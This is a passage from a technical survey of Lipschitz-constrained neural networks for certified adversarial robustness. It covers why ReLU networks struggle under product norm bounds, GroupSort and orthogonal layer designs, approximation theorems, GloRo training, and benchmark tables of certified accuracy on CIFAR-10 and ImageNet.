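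The stricter condition can make certified radii much smaller than the data allow. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) considers two classes whose inputs always lie more than c apart. Some function with constant 2/c then has the correct sign at every point within c/2 of a training input. For 95% of the MNIST digits, the nearest image of a different digit is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance, which would allow a radius of about 2. The paper's ReLU networks, trained with a penalty on the product bound, had considerably weaker certificates than this, even on the training images, and the certificates were hardly any better for larger networks. This suggests that the networks could not represent the required functions.

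### Why ReLU fails on |x|

Network A computes |x| with a product bound of 2. No ReLU network can compute |x| exactly with a Euclidean product bound of 1, by a theorem that Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, the network has one output, and its activation functions act on each neuron separately with slopes between 0 and 1. If the gradient has length 1 at almost every input, the network must be affine. The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output:

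1. The gradient starts as the row of output weights, which has length at most 1.
2. At the last hidden layer, each entry is multiplied by the slope of its neuron. A ReLU neuron that is off deletes its entry.
3. The next weight matrix cannot lengthen the vector, and neither can any earlier layer.
4. For the gradient to arrive with length 1, no step may shorten it. Every neuron with a nonzero output weight must therefore have slope 1 at almost every input. Its activation function then only adds a constant, so the last two weight matrices merge into one.
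5. Repeating the argument removes the remaining hidden layers and leaves a single affine map.

The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and it is not affine, so no such network can compute it.

A deep enough network can still come close to |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. With two neurons per layer, each layer's values are a point in the plane, and the inputs start as a straight segment through the origin. Each layer rotates the plane and applies ReLU to one coordinate, while a large bias keeps the other neuron active. With the right rotations, ReLU leaves the positive half of the segment unchanged and removes a small component from the negative half, which turns the negative half by an angle of π/N and multiplies its length by cos(π/N). After N layers the two halves point the same way, and the network computes x for positive inputs and cos(π/N)^N·|x| for negative ones.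 The factor cos(π/N)^N is 0.61 for 10 layers, 0.95 for 100 and 0.99 for 500. Rotations have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1 at every depth.

Extra depth does not help with the ℓ∞ norm, under which a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For a function of one variable, Huster and colleagues define the intrinsic variability of the slope as the total absolute change in the slope plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. It is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x| and 2|s| for an affine function with slope s. The variability of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their variabilities, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. ReLU never increases the variability. Where it cuts off a dip, the slope goes from negative to 0 to positive, and the original slope changed by at least as much between the same two values. A network with product bound k therefore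 has a variability of at most 2k, so |x| requires k ≥ 2.

The same argument limits how closely a network can approximate a function. A network within e of |x| between −1 and 1 must have a slope of −(1 − 2e) or less somewhere on the left and 1 − 2e or more somewhere on the right, so its variability is at least 4(1 − 2e). For k = 1 the variability cannot exceed 2, so the error is at least 1/4, which the function |x|/2 + 1/4 achieves. A zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 and m corners needs a product bound of at least m + 1. The rotating network above is a counterexample to Huster and colleagues' claim that the limit carries over to spectral norms.

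These limits arise only when the certificate has to be a product of separate layer norms. Network A is a ReLU network that computes |x| exactly and has Lipschitz constant 1. SeqLip and LipSDP both prove that constant, and Huster and colleagues obtain it from a bound that treats the two layers together.

### Sorting instead of switching off

To keep this simple certificate, Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin uses groups of two and maps (s, t) to (max(s, t), min(s, t)). As long as the order within each group stays the same, sorting applies a fixed permutation, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves every vector's ℓp norm for every p. GroupSort is nonlinear because the permutation changes when the order does.

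One MaxMin pair computes |x| with a Euclidean product bound of 1:

- The first weight matrix turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2). Its spectral norm is 1.
- MaxMin sorts the two values into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
- The output weights (1/√2, −1/√2) also have norm 1, and give |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

If ReLU replaced MaxMin, one of the two neurons would always be off and the slope would be halved. For the ℓ∞ norm, the input weights can be 1 and −1 and the output weights 1 and 0. MaxMin networks can also represent every function that ReLU networks can under the same constraints, because pairing a neuron with a constant 0 gives max(z, 0), which is ReLU.

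Anil and colleagues tested the difference by estimating a Wasserstein distance in many dimensions. One distribution puts all its mass at the origin and the other spreads it evenly over the sphere of radius 1, so the distance is 1. The best critic is a cone, which has slope 1 everywhere. They trained networks with constrained spectral norms and obtained these estimates:

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
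|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU limited how steep classifiers became, even though a classifier does not need slope 1 everywhere. For MNIST classifiers with a certified constant of 10, the largest Jacobian norm on the training data was about 8 with ReLU and close to 10 with GroupSort. The constraint also pushed ReLU neurons to stay active. In the most extreme case, about 10% of them were active for every training image, so they added no nonlinearity.

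### Approximating every Lipschitz function

Anil and colleagues also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every real-valued function with constant 1, provided that one chooses the layer norms suitably. The proof uses a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about which families of functions can approximate all continuous ones. Take a closed and bounded region and a family of functions on it with constant at most 1. Suppose the family has two properties:

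- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the family also belong to it.
- For any two different points x and y, and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in the family equals a at x and b at y.

Then for every target g with constant at most 1 and every ε > 0, the family contains a function within ε of g on the whole region. The proof builds this function from minima and maxima:

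1. Fix a point x. For each point y, choose a function in the family that equals g at both x and y. This is possible because g has constant at most 1.
2. By continuity, this function stays below g + ε in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region.
3. The minimum of the corresponding functions is below g + ε everywhere and still equals g at x.
4. This minimum is above g − ε in a neighbourhood of x. Repeat the construction for other points x until finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the region. The maximum of the corresponding minima is above g − ε everywhere and still below g + ε.

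For inputs measured in the Euclidean norm, each row of the network's first weight matrix must have Euclidean length at most 1. In every later matrix, the absolute values in each row must add up to at most 1. With the hidden layers measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the product of the matrix norms then bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by 1. An affine function can match any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function can take at two given points. To compute the maximum of two networks, one places them side by side, sorts their outputs with a final MaxMin pair and selects the larger. This adds rows and zeros to the matrices but does not increase any row's norm, so the limits still hold.

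This construction may need many layers. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, prove that three weight matrices are enough for the ℓ∞ norm if each activation sorts its whole layer. Every continuous piecewise affine function is a minimum of maxima of affine functions, so the first sort can find the maxima and the second their minimum. The networks they trained with only two weight matrices failed to fit a simple surface made of three flat pieces, but they do not prove that such networks cannot fit it.

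### When every layer has spectral norm 1

Many practical designs limit the spectral norm of every layer, and the Stone–Weierstrass proof does not cover them. Placing two networks side by side can raise the spectral norm of the first matrix from 1 to √2, for example when each network's first matrix is the single weight 1. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with this limit can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) states that they can if the last layer may have norm √2. That factor is enough for one maximum of two networks, but the proof combines many networks, and placing n of them side by side can raise the norm to √n.

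*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) proves that 1-Lipschitz MaxMin networks cannot exactly represent a simple zigzag on the whole line. The zigzag rises with slope 1 up to x = −1/2, falls with slope −1 until x = 1/2, and then rises with slope 1 again. A MaxMin pair is equivalent to a rotation, an absolute value of one coordinate, and another rotation. Suppose the first absolute value that has any effect acts on θx + b, which is 0 at x₀. Before this step, the hidden vectors for x₀ − t and x₀ + t differ by 2tθ in that coordinate, and afterwards they agree in it. The squared distance between them is therefore at most 4t²(1 − θ²), and later layers cannot increase it. The network's difference quotient for this pair is thus at most √(1 − θ²) < 1 for every t. The zigzag's quotient approaches 1 as t grows, so the network cannot compute it.

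The proof uses inputs that are arbitrarily far apart, so it does not rule out a good approximation on a bounded interval. Prach and Lampert found that three-layer MaxMin networks with 40 neurons per layer could not fit the zigzag between −3 and 3, but deeper or differently trained networks might do better.

A zigzag activation function with two corners, whose positions the network learns, lets networks of width 2 represent every piecewise linear function of one variable with Lipschitz constant at most 1 while keeping every spectral norm at 1. In image classification, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was higher with this activation than with MaxMin in seven of nine comparisons, but by at most 1 percentage point. The limits on MaxMin networks may therefore matter little for such tasks.

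### ReLU in a residual network

ReLU can also preserve the gradient if it sits inside a suitable residual block. The function x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its constant is 1, although the usual bound for a residual block, 1 + Lip(φ), gives 3. The general form is

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

The block's Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D contains the slopes of the neurons. This matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, so the block's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With a single neuron and the largest allowed τ, the block folds space along a hyperplane by reflecting one side onto the other. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2) and τ = 2, it turns two numbers into their maximum and minimum, as MaxMin does.

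Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove two approximation theorems for networks of such blocks with a single output. One theorem allows unlimited width and depth and starts each network with an affine map from the input to the hidden dimension. Among these networks, those with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can approximate every function with constant at most 1 on a closed and bounded region. The theorem does not limit the norm of the affine map, so the layer norms alone do not certify the network's constant. Existing implementations usually keep this norm at 1, and the theorem does not show that networks with this restriction can still approximate every such function.

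The other theorem comes with a certificate. It shows that, for d inputs, networks of width d + 3 can exactly represent every piecewise affine function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, if they have constrained affine maps between their blocks and their depth can grow. The networks keep a copy of the input in d coordinates and compute the affine pieces from it one at a time. Two more coordinates hold the values being compared, and the last stores the largest minimum found so far. Some of the affine maps have Euclidean norm above 1, but the certificate still works because no layer increases distances in a mixed norm. This norm is the maximum of the Euclidean length of the d coordinates and the absolute values of the other three.

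### How many parameters the constraint costs

These theorems do not say how large the networks must be. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, answer this for MaxMin networks whose hidden weight matrices have absolute row sums of at most 1. Their targets are functions of q variables on the unit cube with smoothness α. For a whole number α, this means that all partial derivatives up to order α are bounded, or for α = 1 that the function is bounded and Lipschitz. For every α ≥ 1, networks with S parameters can achieve an error of order

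S^(−α/q)

while their certified constants stay below a fixed number that does not depend on the error. This number can be larger than the target's own constant. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 with four inputs takes 10⁸ parameters for α = 1 and 10⁴ for α = 2.

At fixed width, the error of unconstrained ReLU networks with S parameters can shrink like S^(−2α/q), up to logarithms, so they need roughly the square root of the number of parameters that constrained networks need for the same accuracy. The networks that achieve this rate encode information about the target in the digits of a few weights and decode it with very steep functions, which the constraint rules out. González-Sanz and colleagues show that, if the weights are not too large, a constrained family with S parameters contains only about exp(S·log(1/ε)) functions that differ from one another by more than ε. Their rate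 is therefore the best possible for such families when α > 1, up to logarithms.

The constraint does not slow learning from noisy data in the same way. With n samples, the constrained network that best fits the data has an expected squared error of order n^(−2α/(2α+q)), up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better exponent for all targets of this smoothness. For α = 2 and q = 4, a hundred times as much data reduces the squared error about tenfold. The theorem assumes that training finds the best fit, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

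Ordinary ReLU networks can also have useful approximation rates if the certificate accounts for neurons that are never active at the same time. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a split spectral norm product. For each weight matrix, it uses the largest spectral norm among submatrices for sets of neurons in which no two have exactly opposite inputs, such as x and −x. This gives the exact constant, 1, for both network A and network B. For network B, the product bound, SeqLip and LipSDP all give 2.

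Shi, Chen and colleagues show how to avoid large norms when approximating x². The standard method applies the tent function repeatedly to produce zigzags, and in its usual form each application multiplies the product bound by 6√2, or about 8.5. After ten applications the bound is about 2 billion, although the true slope is 1,024. Shi, Chen and colleagues instead scale each zigzag down so that its slope stays at 1 or −1, which makes each zigzag a fold of the previous one. To approximate x², the network subtracts these zigzags from x, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

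With the width and the split product held fixed, Shi, Chen and colleagues obtain an error of order D^(−s/d), up to logarithms, for D hidden layers, d inputs and smoothness s. Without a limit on the norms, the exponent is again twice as large. The result requires a sufficiently smooth target, and their optimal learning rate requires s > d/2 + 1, according to González-Sanz and colleagues. The rate therefore doesn't cover functions that are merely Lipschitz, such as |x|, even though network A represents |x| exactly. González-Sanz and colleagues also note that the paper's first public version omits the detailed proofs.

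### Several outputs

Most approximation theorems for networks with certified Lipschitz constants are about networks with one output. Anil and colleagues extend theirs to several outputs when both inputs and outputs are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The extension works because a vector-valued function then has Lipschitz constant at most 1 exactly when each of its components does.

Under the Euclidean norm, taking the maximum of two functions in each component can increase the Lipschitz constant. For t > 0, the functions (t, 0) and (0, t) both have constant 1, but their maximum is (t, t), which has constant √2. The Stone–Weierstrass argument therefore fails at its first condition. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* notes that if each of m components is approximated separately, the combined network may have a constant of up to √m.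 Murari and colleagues prove that residual networks can approximate every vector-valued function with constant 1, but the approximating networks may have larger constants. They leave enforcing the constraint to future research.

Certifying each of a classifier's m scores separately, instead of the whole score vector, shrinks the certified radius by a factor of at most √2 for the same margin. If each score has Euclidean constant 1, the difference between two scores has constant at most 2, so the certified radius is at least half the margin. A certificate of 1 for the whole vector would give a radius of the margin divided by √2. The factor √2 does not grow with the number of classes, as √m does.

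## Training a network to meet a certified bound

Constraining every layer's norm keeps the product bound small, but gradient descent can violate this constraint. A step that lowers the training loss may raise a matrix's norm from 1 to 1.01, and 50 layers with norm 1.01 have a product bound of 1.64. One remedy is to train free parameters and compute the weights from them with a formula that guarantees the constraint for any parameter values. The alternative is to add a computable bound on the Lipschitz constant to the training loss, so that training lowers the bound along with the errors.

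### Matrices that cannot stretch

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This limits the largest stretch factor to 1 but leaves the imbalance between directions. For example, a matrix that multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.5 will multiply them by 1 and 1/6 after normalisation, and ten such layers shrink the second coordinate by a factor of about 60 million. The power method also tends to underestimate the norm during training, so the normalised matrix may still stretch some inputs slightly.

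Orthogonal matrices avoid the imbalance because all their singular values are 1. One way to make W nearly orthogonal is to repeatedly replace it with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. If every s starts between 0 and 2, each result is at most 1 in absolute value, so W is 1-Lipschitz after the first step, even if it is not yet orthogonal.

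The Cayley transform gives an orthogonal matrix directly. It takes any square matrix θ, forms S = θ − θᵀ, and returns (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹. For 2 × 2 matrices, S has one free number, a, and the result is a rotation by twice the arctangent of a. Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) instead approximates the exponential of S with the first few terms of its series. Too few terms can break the guarantee. Stopping after the quadratic term, for example, turns a rotation by 1 radian into a map with norm 1.12.

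Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid such approximations with the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V has one column, this matrix reflects space across the hyperplane perpendicular to that column. With n columns, it reverses n directions and leaves the rest unchanged. A single such layer cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, but in their experiments deep networks of these layers did as well as networks built from more general ones.

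Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) need neither an inverse nor an iteration. They apply the matrix

W·T^(−1/2), where T is diagonal and T_ii = Σ_j |(WᵀW)_ij|

The matrix WT^(−1/2) has norm at most 1. Since |2vᵢvⱼ| ≤ vᵢ² + vⱼ², every vector v satisfies ‖Wv‖² ≤ Σ T_ii·vᵢ². Substituting v = T^(−1/2)x gives ‖WT^(−1/2)x‖² ≤ ‖x‖².

If the columns of W are perpendicular, this formula only scales each one to length 1. Otherwise it can shrink them too much. Three columns of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart, give a layer with norm 0.87. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, which removes most of this loss. (Their paper prints the exponent as −1, which would turn the 1 × 1 matrix 0.1 into a layer with slope 10.)

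### Layers that include the activation

Convex potential layers (CPL) are the residual blocks from the previous section with the largest allowed step:

x − (2/‖W‖²)·W·ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here, too, the estimate of the norm must not be too low. If the true norm is 3 and the power method returns 2.9, the layer's constant can be 1.14.

CPL uses a single step size for all neurons, so the largest stretch determines how much the others can do. Suppose W multiplies the two coordinates by 3 and 0.5, and there are no biases. The layer then replaces the first coordinate x₁ by −|x₁|, but changes positive values of the second by only 6%. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) replace ‖W‖² with a separate number for each neuron:

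x − 2W·T⁻¹·ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where T_ii = Σ_j |(WᵀW)_ij|·q_j/q_i

Training can choose any positive numbers q. In the example T has entries 9 and 0.25, and the layer folds both coordinates completely.

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layers come from the same inequalities as LipSDP. Each layer computes

√2·AᵀΨ·ReLU(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

and Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix. A version of the Cayley transform supplies A and B. To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, let Δ be the difference between two inputs, let p and q be the changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs, and write w = BᵀΨq. The output changes by √2·AᵀΨq. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared length of this change is

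2‖Ψq‖² − 2‖w‖²

For each neuron, qᵢ² ≤ qᵢpᵢ. Multiplying by the squared entries of Ψ and adding up gives ‖Ψq‖² ≤ √2·w·Δ, because p = √2·Ψ⁻¹BΔ. The squared change in the output is therefore at most

2√2·w·Δ − 2‖w‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − √2·w‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖²

One Sandwich layer can reproduce network A. With Ψ = I, A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2 and B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, the layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with a certified constant of 1, although the product bound for the same weights is 2.

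### Fitting a step with slope at most 10

The software package RobustNeuralNetworks.jl implements Sandwich layers. Its tutorial *Fitting a Curve with LBDN* fits a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, using 61 evenly spaced points between −0.3 and 0.3. The last 0 and the first 1 are 0.01 apart, so an unconstrained network could pass through every point with a slope of 100 between them.

The tutorial's network has four hidden layers of 16 neurons and a certified constant of 10. To climb from 0 to 1 at slope 10, it needs a ramp at least 0.1 wide. The tutorial compares the network with the ramp from −0.05 to 0.05, which has a mean squared error of 0.0139 on these points. (Moving the ramp left by half a grid step lowers this to 0.0135, the smallest error possible, because the value at x = 0 is 1.)

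| Passes through the data | Mean squared error | Largest slope between neighbouring points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0179 | 9.21 |
| 200 | 0.0153 | 9.84 |
| 300 | 0.0148 | 9.95 |

After 300 passes the gap is 10/9.95, or about 1.005. The fit needed nearly all the slope the constraint allowed, so training could succeed only if the bound was nearly exact.

### Penalising sampled slopes

If the bound is not built into the layers, the training loss has to limit the network's slope. The loss can penalise steep difference quotients between sampled inputs, but this does not certify the network, even if every sampled pair meets the target slope. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of penalty and a target of 0.032. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs still exceeded the target on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the average quotient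 was 0.081. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette, a small set of photographs.

### GloRo networks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train with a proved bound instead. Their GloRo networks have one extra class, which means "not certified". Suppose the network gives class j the highest score, ε is the required radius, and K_ij bounds the Lipschitz constant of the margin between classes j and i. The score of the extra class is

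max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε·K_ij)

The extra class's score is the highest score a rival class could reach if it gained the whole worst-case change in the margin, εK. For example, if the two highest scores are 5 and 3, ε = 0.5 and K = 2, the extra class scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. This is below 5, so the network certifies its answer. If K is 6 instead, the extra class scores 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, which is above 5, so the network does not certify its answer.

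The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary training counts an error whenever that class has the highest score. Training can correct the error by raising the margin or by lowering K. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not help, since K grows by the same factor.

K comes from the product bound. During training, a few power-method steps per update are enough, because the weights change slowly and each update can start from the previous vectors. For the final certificate, Leino and colleagues run the method until it converges. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images then took 0.4 seconds.

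To test how tight the bounds were, they started from 100 random pairs of test images and moved both images by gradient ascent, for 7,500 steps, to increase the difference quotient of the margin. The MNIST network was trained for a radius of 1.58 and the other two for 36/255, all in the Euclidean norm:

| Data | Certified bound | Largest quotient | Gap | Certified bound after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
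| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 54,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 12 million |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 22 million |

The product bound is fairly tight on MNIST and looser on the larger images. For the ordinary MNIST network, the same search found a quotient of only 140, so the gap was nearly 400. Part of the gap on Tiny-ImageNet may be sampling error, since the search is harder with more pixels.

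The CIFAR-10 network certified 58% of test images using a Lipschitz bound of 15.8. A bound of 11.0 would raise this to 64%. The true constant is at least 11.0, so even the exact global constant could not certify more than that with this network. Certifying more would need larger margins or a local bound.

### The cost of a loose bound

A certificate that is twice the true constant halves the certified radius of a finished network, and during training it also makes the network flatter than the limit requires. In the step example, a certified limit of 10 would allow a true slope of only 5. The ramp would have to be 0.2 wide, and its mean squared error would nearly double, to 0.027. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, suggests that such over-regularisation may be one reason why certified accuracy lags far behind ordinary accuracy. *LiST*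 (2026) notes that a rigid constraint often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certification needs.

However, training can reduce the looseness. Many different weights compute the same function, and a penalty on the product bound favours those with the smallest bound. In the rescaled version of network A, for example, training can undo the rescaling and lower the bound from about 1,000 to 2. This changes no outputs, so the ordinary loss stays the same.

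Kuang and colleagues prove that a penalty can make the product bound tight for their chain of matrices whose product is the identity. The bound is smallest exactly when it equals the true constant, 1. Training can change every weight, so this result holds even for the example with the 45-degree rotation, where rescaling did not help. The theorem covers only networks without activation functions. The evidence for practical networks is experimental and includes the GloRo network's small gap on MNIST.

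*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* penalises a tighter bound by adding the squared LipSDP bound to the loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Finding the best weights is hard, but the problem becomes convex if one fixes the output weights, the LipSDP multipliers and the activation pattern at each training point. A solver can then find the best network with those choices. The result is never worse than the starting network, because the starting network is one of the candidates.

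### Global bounds and sharp corners

A global bound also has to cover the region where the network is steepest, even if that region is far from the data. In principle, this need not reduce certified accuracy. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, some other function certifies the same points with its global constant. Points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would belong to both classes. The new function can therefore be the distance to a boundary halfway between neighbouring points of different classes, with a sign for the class. It has Lipschitz constant 1 and exceeds ε in absolute value at every point in the set.

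A piecewise linear network may need many neurons to approximate the distance to a decision boundary. Leino's later paper considers a boundary with a right-angled corner. The points at distance ε from the corner form an arc, but without extra neurons the network's level lines run parallel to the edges and meet in a square corner. In two dimensions, the network fails to certify 21% of the square of width ε outside the corner, although those points are safe. In ten dimensions, the share is 99.8%. Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy.

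### Sines and cosines with a learned scale

Kuang and colleagues designed an activation function around the product bound. Their quadrature networks replace each neuron's value x with the pair (cos x, sin x). This pair moves around the unit circle at unit speed as x changes, so the activation never flattens out, whereas ReLU is flat for negative inputs.

Pairing sine with cosine also makes biases unnecessary, since sin(x + b) = sin b·cos x + cos b·sin x. For example, sin x + sin(x + π) is always 0, but its product bound is 2 when it is written as two sine neurons with biases. With one sine and one cosine neuron instead, both output weights are 0, so the bound is 0.

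Each neuron also has a learned scale λ > 0 and outputs λ·cos(x/λ) and λ·sin(x/λ). A large λ gives a long, tall wave that is almost straight near 0, and a small λ gives short ripples. The slopes are −sin(x/λ) and cos(x/λ), whose squares always add to 1, so λ changes the function without affecting the bound. If a layer multiplies the cosines by a matrix A and the sines by a matrix B, it contributes to the product the spectral norm of (A B), the matrix formed by placing A and B side by side.

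Training minimises the loss plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps, the algorithm multiplies μ by the current bound divided by the target, which raises μ when the bound is above the target and lowers it when the bound is below. The bound therefore hovers around the target and can end slightly above it, as in one of the MNIST runs, where the final bound was 77.60 for a target of 77.43. With constrained layers, the certified bound equals the target by construction.

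The MNIST experiment used ten targets from 10 to 100 and hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the average training loss near the end of training for four targets. For the two penalty methods, the average includes only steps at which the bound met the target.

| Target | CPL | Sandwich | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
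| 21.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Quadrature networks had the lowest loss at the seven loosest of the ten targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. Replacing ReLU with the sine and cosine pair reduced the loss by a factor of six at a target of 10, but by slightly less than half at 100. At loose targets, much of the advantage over the constrained layers therefore came from the training method rather than the activation. The differences in loss mattered little in practice on this task, since test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target.

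Kuang and colleagues ran a harder test, reconstructing images with autoencoders, which compress each image to a few numbers and then rebuild it. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with the best possible affine map, a projection with Lipschitz constant 1. Every network was also required to have a constant of at most 1. With 8 to 128 numbers stored per image, the quadrature networks' reconstruction error on the training images was 12% to 24% lower than PCA's, while the other networks matched PCA or did worse.

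The comparison is not quite even because each network's constraint applies in a norm learned during training. That norm can weight directions arbitrarily unevenly, so the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant may be well above 1, whereas PCA's is exactly 1.

A search for steep pairs found quotients of 0.52 to 0.76 for the quadrature networks, against certificates of 0.97 to 0.99. Most of this gap probably comes from the search missing steeper pairs. With 8 stored numbers, the CPL network had the same error as PCA to four digits, so it probably computed nearly the same projection. A projection leaves some directions unchanged, so its constant is at least 1 in any norm, but the search found a quotient of only 0.09 for that network.

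### Current certified accuracies

Certification requires large margins as well as a small Lipschitz constant. For a network with constant 1, certifying a Euclidean radius of 36/255 takes a margin of about 0.2. Ordinary classification losses do not target a particular margin, so methods for Lipschitz networks often subtract the required margin from the correct class's score during training. Lai and colleagues argue that such networks have too little capacity to enlarge every margin. Their loss therefore stops rewarding increases in margins that are already ample, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

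LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, keeps its matrices orthogonal in a third way, by changing the optimiser. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of the exponential series approximate it accurately enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, the error in the norm is about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

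LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10 without extra training images. The last three columns give the certified accuracy, in percent, at three Euclidean radii. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues.

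| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The best network depends on the radius. AOL has the lowest ordinary accuracy but certifies the most images at a radius of 108/255. The networks also differ in size and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the layer design.

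Adding images from a generative model to the training set raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 to 81.7%. The network had 512 million parameters and an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%. BRONet reached a certified accuracy of 78.3% with such images. More data seems to help in general. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

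On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255, and a separately trained model of the same size certified 22.4% at radius 1. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% at radius 36/255, or 40.7% when trained with generated images. In tests with 400 of the classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

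These radii are small. A Euclidean change of 36/255 can alter one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. Certified accuracy understates the share of images that are safe. *LiST* describes it as a lower limit on the true figure and accuracy under attack as the upper limit. For the GloRo network on CIFAR-10, these limits were 58.4% and 69.2%.

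The percentages assume exact arithmetic. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Float16 has eleven significant binary digits, but Murray's corrected check, which allows for rounding, certified no images in that format.
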